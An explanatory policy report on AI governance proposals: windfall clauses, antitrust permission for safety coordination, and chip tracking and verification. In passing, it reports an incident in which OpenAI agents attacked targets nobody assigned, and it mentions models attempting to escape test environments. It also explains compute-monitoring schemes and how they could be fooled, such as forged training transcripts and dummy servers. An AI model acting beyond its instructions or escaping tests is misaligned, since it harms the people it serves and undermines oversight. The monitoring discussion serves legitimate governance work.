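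The alternative is for governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and that states are probably better at collecting money, and they wanted a well-designed global tax to replace the clause if one ever appeared. They preferred the clause in the meantime because its supporters need to persuade only a few firms, not a political majority. They also argued that a clause can pay people anywhere, while a national tax mostly benefits the country where the winning firm is based. The argument about borders is as strong as it was, but the one about political majorities is weaker now that American politicians of both parties talk about sharing AI wealth.

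A result in tax theory associated with the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd counts against both the clause and a tax. In their models a lasting tax on the returns to investment slows growth so much that everyone ends up poorer, and the best long-run rate is zero. In the former analyst's example, a project that returns 20% before tax returns only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% clause payment, and few investors would fund it.

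But the 50% rate applies only above 10% of world output, a level that O'Keefe and colleagues found hard to imagine any firm reaching. At the 20% rate, the same project would return 11%. The theory also applies less to rents, which are profits beyond what investors needed to go ahead, and a firm that earned 1% of world output would probably be collecting a lot of rent. However, the clause takes the same share of ordinary returns as of rents. O'Keefe conceded that the report had not dealt with this literature properly, and answered that the benefits of sharing the windfall probably outweigh some lost innovation. That may be right, but nobody has estimated the benefits or the lost innovation.

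### Holding a very rich firm to its word

O'Keefe and colleagues had answers to the simplest ways of evading the clause. A firm could not hide profits in a subsidiary, because the clause would apply to the whole group's accounts. It also would not gain by selling its most valuable AI to a firm that had not signed, because the sale price would count as profit.

The AI researcher Jan Leike thought that a firm with so much at stake would find a way out of the clause. He wrote his critique in 2020, and Cullen O'Keefe (2022) published it as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Leike imagined a firm with $11 trillion in annual profit, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. If the clause's drafters had a budget of $10 million, the firm could outspend them a million to one. He knew of no legal contest in which one side had clearly outspent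 the other by much more than a thousand to one. When McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in 1990, it reportedly spent several million dollars against their £30,000, and the campaigners lost.

Leike said he had made up the numbers, and they overstate the firm's incentive. Under the 2020 schedule, a firm with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion at today's world output, so it would have no reason to spend more than that. The imbalance would still be 200,000 to one.

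Spending on lawyers also has diminishing returns, and the people due to receive the money would have a strong reason to fight for it in court. O'Keefe, who was not persuaded by the critique, wanted a single recipient with a clear interest in suing, and a term making the firm pay the other side's legal fees. These measures would help against a firm that exploits loopholes, but less against one powerful enough to pressure judges or legislators. O'Keefe and colleagues had admitted in 2020 that no contract could solve that problem.

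The most damaging analysis concerns ordinary contract law. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, examined what an English court could do if a firm broke its promise. Suppose that the firm owes an amount L, that a court would make it pay in full with probability p, and that the lawsuit costs it C. Keeping the promise costs L, and breaking it costs pL + C on average. Breaking it is therefore cheaper whenever

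C < (1 − p) × L

With L at $488 billion and p at 90%, a firm would come out ahead if the lawsuit cost it less than about $49 billion. This ignores the damage to its reputation, but p could also be well below 90%. English courts award nothing for a lost chance they regard as "remote speculation", and a judge might see a windfall that way until it arrived. A firm could also sell its technology early to a buyer acting in good faith, and the court would not undo the sale. That weakens the 2020 reply about selling AI, because the price of an unproven system might be far below its eventual value.

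The essay recommends that the contract let a panel of experts, chosen in advance, decide the size of any damages. It also recommends that the firm promise a unique class of shares, because a court is more likely to order the firm to hand those over. Its author saw no foolproof solution.

### Drafts, a recipient and no known signatory

Advocates who call the clause orphaned claim that nobody has drafted one or tried to persuade a company to adopt it. They are nearly right about the drafting, since no ready-made amendment to a company's charter seems to have been published. But *England & Wales & Windfalls* belonged to a planned series on seven legal systems that was meant to lead to a watertight clause. The essay concluded that signing would not breach directors' duties but might breach competition law. Its author shelved the series in 2023 because other research took priority.

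The second half of the claim is harder to check, since approaches to companies are often private. OpenAI certainly knew of the idea, as it helped fund the 2020 report, and O'Keefe's contact address on the report was at OpenAI. The company had also adopted a related measure, capping its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment. No company is known to have adopted the clause itself. In the discussion of *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks knew of no firm that had made a similar commitment and then created a legally binding trust for the money.

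One organisation, the Windfall Trust, did work on who would receive the money. It began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, and was becoming independent in late 2024. Yelizarova, in *Windfall Trust*, described the early aim as building a set of legal entities that could receive funds from a windfall clause. The options under study included a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, an Islamic perpetual trust.

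The Windfall Trust then moved away from the clause. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, calls the original version "likely insufficient for today's landscape", because firms can shift, hide or reinvest their profits to stay below the threshold. She also doubts that AI developers will capture all the gains, since chipmakers, cloud providers and companies that replace their workers may take much of them. Her alternatives are public shareholdings in such firms, a levy on companies that automate large parts of their workforce, and taxes on AI-driven gains that governments pay into an international fund. But shareholdings require guessing early which firms will profit, the levy needs AI developers to enforce it together, and the taxes need governments to cooperate. The trust now publishes a catalogue of many such policies, which its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents as a response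 to economic disruption in general.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Most of the proposals that attracted powerful sponsors in 2025 and 2026 involve public ownership. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a plan for an American sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The order, which the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Structuring a US Sovereign Wealth Fund* discusses, was not specific to AI. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested creating a public wealth fund for citizens, shifting taxation towards capital, and giving workers ways to share the benefits.

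OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further, proposing that OpenAI and other AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares, according to The Fulcrum. Stakes from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would together be worth about $800 billion and provide the starting capital for a fund. Trump, Vice President J.D. Vance, Senator Bernie Sanders and Governor Newsom have promoted their own proposals for a fund. Prospect reports that Trump spoke in June of AI companies "giving back something to the public".

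Shares and a windfall clause pay out in very different circumstances. For simplicity, the table uses world output of $100 trillion and a 5% stake that earns 5% of a firm's pre-tax profit.

| Firm's annual profit | Owed under the windfall clause | Earned by a 5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | $50 billion |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | $100 billion |
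| $10 trillion | $1,809 billion | $500 billion |

The stake brings in more than the clause until profit reaches about 1.3% of world output, after which the clause brings in more. A stake is therefore useful if AI becomes very but not extremely profitable, which is the outcome more people think likely. It is also harder to evade, because the public already owns the shares and doesn't have to sue for them. But it immediately costs the firm's other shareholders something. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a fund of this kind in 2020 and expected companies to resist it for that reason.

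These plans are alternatives to the windfall clause, not new versions of it. None of them binds a firm to pay more as its profits become extreme. O'Keefe and colleagues considered the clause's ability to send money across borders a primary advantage over taxation, and the American funds would drop that feature. Altman's offer comes closest, since a company would volunteer to give something up before the largest profits arrive. But his plan has a precedent in his own 2021 proposal that large corporations contribute shares to a fund for American citizens.

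The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, is another partial substitute. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, writes that the company's 2025 restructuring made it possible for the foundation to draw on significant resources. That money can do good whether or not OpenAI ever earns a windfall, but it does not commit the rest of the industry to sharing its profits.

### Neglect of the draft, triage of the clause

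The field neglected the next step, which was to draft a sample contract. In 2020 this would have taken a lawyer a few weeks, and it would probably have exposed the problem with remedies while signing still cost a firm very little. O'Keefe and colleagues had said that time was short and had asked for exactly this kind of work. A shortage of available labor hardly explains why the most detailed legal follow-up came from a student who then ran out of time.

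It is much less clear that the field neglected a good policy. Leike had a serious objection within a year of the proposal, but it stayed out of public view until 2022, so outsiders could easily have concluded that nobody had examined the clause. Later legal work strengthened the objection. The Windfall Trust had good reason to want the clause to succeed, but after studying it concluded that it needed a major redesign and that other instruments deserved attention. The field examined the clause and gave it lower priority, for reasons that have held up so far. Still, an earlier draft might have led to a better clause, perhaps one based on shares, when companies could have signed it for the price of a large charitable donation.

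## Antitrust permission for AI companies to cooperate on safety

A company can sign a windfall clause on its own, but slowing down for safety is harder to do alone because rivals that don't slow down gain ground. Researchers have therefore suggested that the leading developers agree to slow down together. American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, makes such an agreement risky, so one long-unadopted proposal is for the government to explicitly permit AI companies to cooperate on safety.

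### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without studying their effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

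The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat a pact among AI companies to slow development as a restriction of output. Such a pact risks being held illegal per se, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. The companies would face much less antitrust risk if they agreed to fund safety research together while each set its own timetable, but that agreement wouldn't require any of them to slow down.

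Good motives offer limited protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction, but the Court held that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that justified a joint slowdown by the dangers of racing would be making a similar argument. They could reply that they were delaying an unsafe product rather than keeping its price high, but no court has ruled on such a case involving AI.

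Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic needed no permission for this delay, but it would have needed legal advice if it had first asked OpenAI to promise the same.

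### Four kinds of permission

People in this debate use the word "waiver" for several different things, which offer very different amounts of protection.

| Form of permission | Who grants it | Effect | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption, or waiver in the strict sense | Congress | Takes certain conduct out of the reach of antitrust law | Lawsuits over conduct outside its terms |
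| Statutory safe harbor | Congress | Protects companies that meet set conditions, sometimes only from the harshest penalties | Lawsuits over whether a company met the conditions, and any penalties that still apply |
| Agency guidance | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explains which kinds of cooperation the two agencies consider lawful | Lawsuits by private plaintiffs and states |
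| Business-review letter | The Justice Department | Tells the companies behind a specific plan whether the department currently intends to challenge it | The same lawsuits, and a change of mind at the department |

Antitrust agencies cannot create an exemption by issuing guidance. A legal analysis on Mondaq cites a January 2025 FTC statement on workers who organise as an example. The FTC could explain how it understood the existing labor exemption, but it could not have created one. Guidance governs the agencies' own enforcement. Judges in other cases may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. This limit matters because private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their damages.

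The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already provides a safe harbor. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it exempts ventures that notify the government from triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial for AI companies that want to coordinate their pace. The Act suits a joint safety laboratory much better than an agreement on release dates.

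Cybersecurity offers the best precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a statement that companies could exchange technical information about attacks, such as the signatures of malicious software, without much antitrust risk. Congress went further the next year and exempted such exchanges from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the law was due to lapse on 11 December 2026, and the House had passed an extension to 2035 as part of its annual defense bill.

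### An idea without a draft, 2021 to 2025

Legal scholars took up the problem early. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined forms of cooperation that researchers had proposed for AI developers, mainly under European competition law, and looked for ways to reduce the conflicts they found. Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of the windfall clause report, addressed American law at about the same time. His essay *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* pointed out that the Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional standards that it might otherwise have condemned per se.

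Luke Muehlhauser's list of twelve ideas, published in 2023, included a narrow antitrust safe harbor for collaboration on AI safety and security. He noted that it would need careful scoping to preserve the purpose of antitrust law. In the same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers stop certain work when one of them finds a dangerous capability in a model. They named antitrust law as a major obstacle. By 2025 advocates had listed antitrust permission among their orphaned proposals, and they knew of no draft waiver.

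Anyone drafting a bill would first have had to decide what kind of cooperation to permit, a choice that four years of discussion had left open. Muehlhauser's "collaboration" could mean that companies warn each other about a new kind of attack, or that they agree not to release a model until all of them are ready. An agreement to delay release is much harder to reconcile with antitrust law.

Companies meanwhile went ahead with the easier kind of cooperation without an antitrust exemption. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in 2023, and in 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

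### Amodei's essay and the response

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, and in one of that summer's incidents a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He wanted companies to keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His plan has three steps:

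1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with due attention to the difficulty of verification.

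Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. As Holland & Knight notes, this step requires no agreement between competitors, and bank supervisors already work inside large banks in much the same way. The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

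He thought regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective method, because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. But in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that because laws take time, companies should voluntarily work on standards together in the meantime.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already started on a narrower version. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) dates their bill to July, two months before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have prompted the bill, though it brought it a good deal of attention. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable, the bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies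 to extract their data.

The enforcers responded within days. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and left AI policy to President Trump. The same day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines.

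Two days later Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He said the government was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg report published in Spanish by Perfil. He also said that any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, but none had asked. By 7 October that had changed. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators. Koenig describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than a waiver for conversations.

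### The carve-out and the defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, which makes it an attractive place to attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The headline describes only an attempt, but Bloomberg's source said the Banks–Schiff proposal had been added to a defense bill. These accounts don't establish whether the exemption survived later negotiations.

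The bill then stalled. The House passed its version, but in July a Senate vote to open debate on its own version failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the bill's funding level and to Trump's military actions involving Iran, neither of which concerned AI. According to Lau and colleagues, members of Congress were still negotiating the final text on 1 December, with export limits on chips getting most of the attention. By then, Congress had not enacted the antitrust exemption, and nobody had publicly confirmed that the final text would include it.

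Even if the exemption is in the final text, it will not authorise Amodei's second step, because the three subjects Bloomberg lists all concern information. A company could use the exemption to warn a competitor that a model had tried to escape its test environment, but not to agree with the competitor on when to resume training.

### Warnings, standards and pace

Existing law probably allows most exchanges of warnings. The analysis on Mondaq likens incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to the technical data that the 2014 statement covers. Companies can share these without discussing prices, costs or plans. Officials who served under presidents of both parties take a similar view. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit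 it.

Some warnings are harder to separate from business secrets. If a developer tells its rivals that a model gained a dangerous skill halfway through training, they also learn roughly how capable its next product will be and when it may appear. Developers could instead send such reports through a government body or an independent evaluator, which would remove the commercial details before passing them on.

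An agreement on pace is at the other extreme. Amodei suggested limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Each would limit how fast a company can improve its product, and the companies would be making the promise to their direct competitors. The 2014 statement offers little help here because it distinguishes technical data from competitively sensitive information.

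Common standards fall in between. Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint that requires a developer to obtain particular safety certifications before continuing once its model can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate. This resembles the product standards that many industries lawfully write, but it also stops development for as long as certification takes. A court might treat the rule as a safety test if the developers expect certification to take a week, but the rule is close to a joint pause if they expect it to take a year and chose it for that reason. The court's treatment would probably also depend on who wrote the standard, whether companies could reject it, and whether smaller firms could meet it.

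Talking publicly about coordination has already exposed AI companies to a private antitrust suit. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for triple damages, claiming that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also argue that his request for a waiver shows that the companies knew of the legal risk, and that OpenAI's decision not to wait for one shows intent.

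The suit may well fail, because executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to carry it out, and talking about safety does not by itself amount to a promise to slow down. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Still, the case shows a practical limit of reassurance from the enforcers, since consumers could sue over a particular plan even if Woodward promised that the Justice Department would not.

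### Would a waiver protect the largest companies?

Ferguson objected that the leading companies want both regulation, which would raise the cost of entering the market, and an antitrust exemption, which would let incumbents compete less hard. He called the combination "moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned companies "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

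These critics have good reason to examine the companies' interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's case for coordination includes the claim that developers could do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Wanting this makes sense if competition makes companies careless, but it is also almost exactly what antitrust law exists to prevent, because the fear of losing customers is supposed to keep companies improving their products.

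Amodei's supporters can answer that a slowdown at the frontier need not favour the leader. If a limit applies only to the most capable models, a leader that agrees to it gives up part of its lead, because companies below the limit can keep improving and catch up. This reply works for a cap on capabilities, but not for a rule that requires every developer to pay for expensive tests. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford burdens that established ones can bear. The reply also fails if the leaders stop at the limit together and use the pause to sign up customers.

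Congress could remove much of the danger of collusion by writing the permission narrowly. It could list the subjects that companies may discuss, require a government official at every meeting, give small developers access to the results and set an expiry date. The charge that cooperation would protect established companies from new competitors is therefore much stronger against the broad exemption that Koenig describes than against the Banks–Schiff proposal, which covers threats that a new company would also want to hear about.

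### What early guidance could have saved

The official answer that companies need no exemption to exchange warnings is persuasive. Kanter, Woodward and Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, all considered existing law broadly sufficient, and the largest developers acted as if they agreed. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room than the argument over a waiver suggests. Anyone who left this part of the proposal alone between 2021 and 2025 for that reason judged well.

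But few people are on record giving that reason at the time, and an exemption was never the only option. The Justice Department could have extended the 2014 statement to AI without a vote in Congress. A company could have requested a business-review letter for one defined arrangement, such as a shared channel for reporting escape attempts. An advocacy group could have drafted either request in a few weeks. Yet in September 2026 Woodward was still waiting for his first call from a frontier developer. It looks like easy preparation was neglected, even if the harm was modest because the largest companies were willing to talk anyway. Smaller developers with fewer lawyers probably had more to gain from written guidance.

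Asking early would also have been legally safer, because a company that asks what the law allows before talking to its rivals looks careful. Anthropic asked after talks with its rivals had begun, and in the same essay that called for a slowdown, so the plaintiffs could present its question as an admission.

Ferguson opposed an exemption, and Kanter denied that companies need to coordinate to make safe products, but neither showed that an agreement to slow AI development would be lawful. Guidance issued in 2023 could not have made such an agreement lawful, but it might have established three years earlier that companies wanting a joint slowdown needed an act of Congress. Somebody could then have started drafting one.

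There was a reasonable case for waiting. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He had a stake in that conclusion, since outsiders were then asking the company he led to pause, but others made the same point. On that view, permission to coordinate on pace would have been premature until shortly before he asked for it.

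Direct regulation may also be a better solution than permission. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. If Congress set a limit, companies could obey it without having to agree on anything with their rivals, so permission to agree on pace would be useful only until the law took effect. Since the permission would also require an act of Congress, it makes sense only if Congress would pass it much sooner than the regulation. By the start of December, Congress had not enacted even the exemption for sharing warnings.

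## Tracking and locating AI chips

A speed limit on AI development works only if somebody can tell when a company breaks it. Code leaves little for an inspector to see, but the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories. Researchers have therefore proposed that governments track where advanced chips are and which large training runs use them. The usual objection is that such a rule would be unenforceable, because nobody could detect breaches or nobody could punish them. That objection has to be judged separately for location and use, because locating a chip is much easier than finding out what it computes.

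### Shavit's monitoring scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper named after a language model of the time, described how a government could check that nobody had used a large number of chips for a forbidden training run. The rules might come from a national law or a treaty. They could limit the total compute, the kind of training data or the abilities of the finished model. Shavit wanted the system to withstand government hackers, and he also wanted developers to be able to prove their compliance without showing inspectors their models or data. His design has three parts:

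1. **The chip logs snapshots.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and in a large run each chip holds a portion of them. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses its work, copies that portion into the owner's storage and computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that in practice only the same data can produce. The fingerprint goes somewhere the owner cannot alter it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could prepare for it.
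2. **The developer proves how it trained the model.** It keeps a transcript containing the settings, the training data in order and intermediate copies of the weights. When inspectors find a fingerprint on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript that leads to it. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspectors repeat a few stretches and check that the weights come out nearly the same. They do this on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection.
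3. **Governments supervise the supply chain.** In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips. An international group of governments would count the chips as they left, enter each one in a directory of owners and update the directory after every sale. Without it, a developer could train on chips that the inspectors had never heard of.

Inspectors would then pick chips at random from the directory and examine them on site or have them shipped to a neutral site. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read the fingerprints and look for tampering. Shavit thought physical inspection was necessary because someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protections, but usually not without visibly damaging it.

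### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a developer's chips took part in a forbidden run. One random inspection misses those chips with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent inspections all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If *f* is 1% and inspectors check 300 chips, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This chance is practically the same whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million. A single chip is enough, because its fingerprint requires the developer to account for the whole run.

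The formula assumes that every chip used in a violation holds evidence of it. Shavit's fuller version allows for chips that happen to have recorded nothing. If a chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average and inspectors check a month of records, about 5% of the chips used in the violation will have no fingerprint, which lowers the chance of detection only to 94%.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise the evidence, and mistakes here matter more. If they missed it on half of the chips they examined that carried it, 300 inspections would succeed only 78% of the time. Avellar and Grunewald give an example of this risk in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme in which inspectors were allegedly shown dummy servers in place of real ones already shipped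 to China.

A small run on a few chips is hard to find in a large stock. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

| Size of the training run, in operations | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
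| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Runs just above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore be fairly easy to police. Shavit assumed faster chips than those used for the table and estimated that about 232 inspectors could find any run of roughly 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

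These figures cover only chips that inspectors know about and are allowed to monitor. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work. Shavit knew of no reliable way to distinguish that work from training, so he accepted that some chips would have to be exempt.

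The transcript check is the weakest part of the scheme. Shavit borrowed it from a method for proving who trained a model, which other researchers had already fooled. His version has to be harder to fool, because a cheater knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on forging a false one than on the original training. He left a provably secure check to future research and described his paper as a high-level design with open problems, so by his own account the full scheme was premature.

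### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip needs much less equipment to show where it is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the chip only has to prove its identity, and advanced AI chips already contain a secret key for that purpose. A *landmark server* at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with the key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

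Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so for a reply that takes *t* milliseconds

maximum distance = 200 km × *t* / 2

A 10-millisecond round trip over fibre puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. Some links are faster than fibre, but even light in a vacuum would cover only 1,500 kilometres each way in that time.

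This method is more useful when the server is far from the country being ruled out. Singapore is more than 1,500 kilometres from mainland China, so a chip that answers a server there within 10 milliseconds cannot be on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to answer a server there within about 1.4 milliseconds for China to be ruled out. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of servers near the places where smuggling is most likely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that combining estimates from several servers can also narrow down the area where a chip could be.

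A slow reply proves little about a chip's location, since the chip may be far away or the connection may be poor. A chip that doesn't reply at all could be broken, still in its crate, or in a Chinese data centre with no link to the server. A missing reply is suspicious only if somebody has a list of the chips that should reply, which is why Avellar and Grunewald also want a central register. When something looked wrong, officials could ask for a video tour or visit in person.

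They could also pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres could probably cope with the removals, because they replace faulty chips anyway. In one group of 1,056 chips, the operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

The signal checks themselves would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. A determined owner could interfere with the timing, the chip's key or the servers. The two researchers still rate the method as difficult to evade, though they say their ratings are judgments, not test results.

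They also think it could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years, called the method relatively imprecise and doubted that the software protections on current chips were secure enough. The two assessments may differ because they assume different opponents. A broker who resells servers for profit will often give up if cheating becomes expensive, while a national intelligence agency has the resources to keep trying.

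### What a chip's location does not reveal

A landmark server can check that a chip is in an approved building in Malaysia, but not who is using it or whether it is forecasting the weather or training a frontier model. This gap is already large, because Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips rent them abroad, where the chips could still pass a location check. Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asian data centres from the American company Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

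A cloud company's records can fill part of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors estimate each customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed used and the length of use. A customer that used 10,000 chips for 90 days, at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold for its heaviest duties but below California's threshold.

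The auditor would learn that the customer had enough compute for a training run of that size, but not whether one took place, because the customer could have used the compute to answer users' questions with an existing model. A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, which would then have to compare records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this audit as moderately effective. They give a low rating to the easier check, whether a customer's stated purpose fits its line of business, because a front company could pass it.

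A report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describes more powerful tools meant for agreements between rival states, such as an international ban. Devices that both sides have approved would record samples of the data passing between servers, and tamper-proof servers would run only permitted work. This equipment would be far more intrusive than a timed signal.

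### The Chip Security Act

American politicians took up chip tracking to stop smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many have got there anyway. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, planned a bill to make such chips report roughly which country they were in. He also wanted to prevent chips without a proper export licence from starting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. That month, sponsors from both parties, including Foster, introduced the Chip Security Act, which dealt with location but gave nobody the power to switch a chip off.

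The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether they have been diverted. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion.

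The department could choose something other than signal checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options, including "periodic" audits of the buyer's premises. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for a periodic visit, so inspections have to be random or at very short notice. The sampling formula supports this objection, because 300 inspections give a 95% chance of detection only if the owner cannot predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

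The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". They were new and had not been tested against smugglers, although researchers had built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia had also introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps customers monitor their chips and can estimate where the chips are, partly from network delay.

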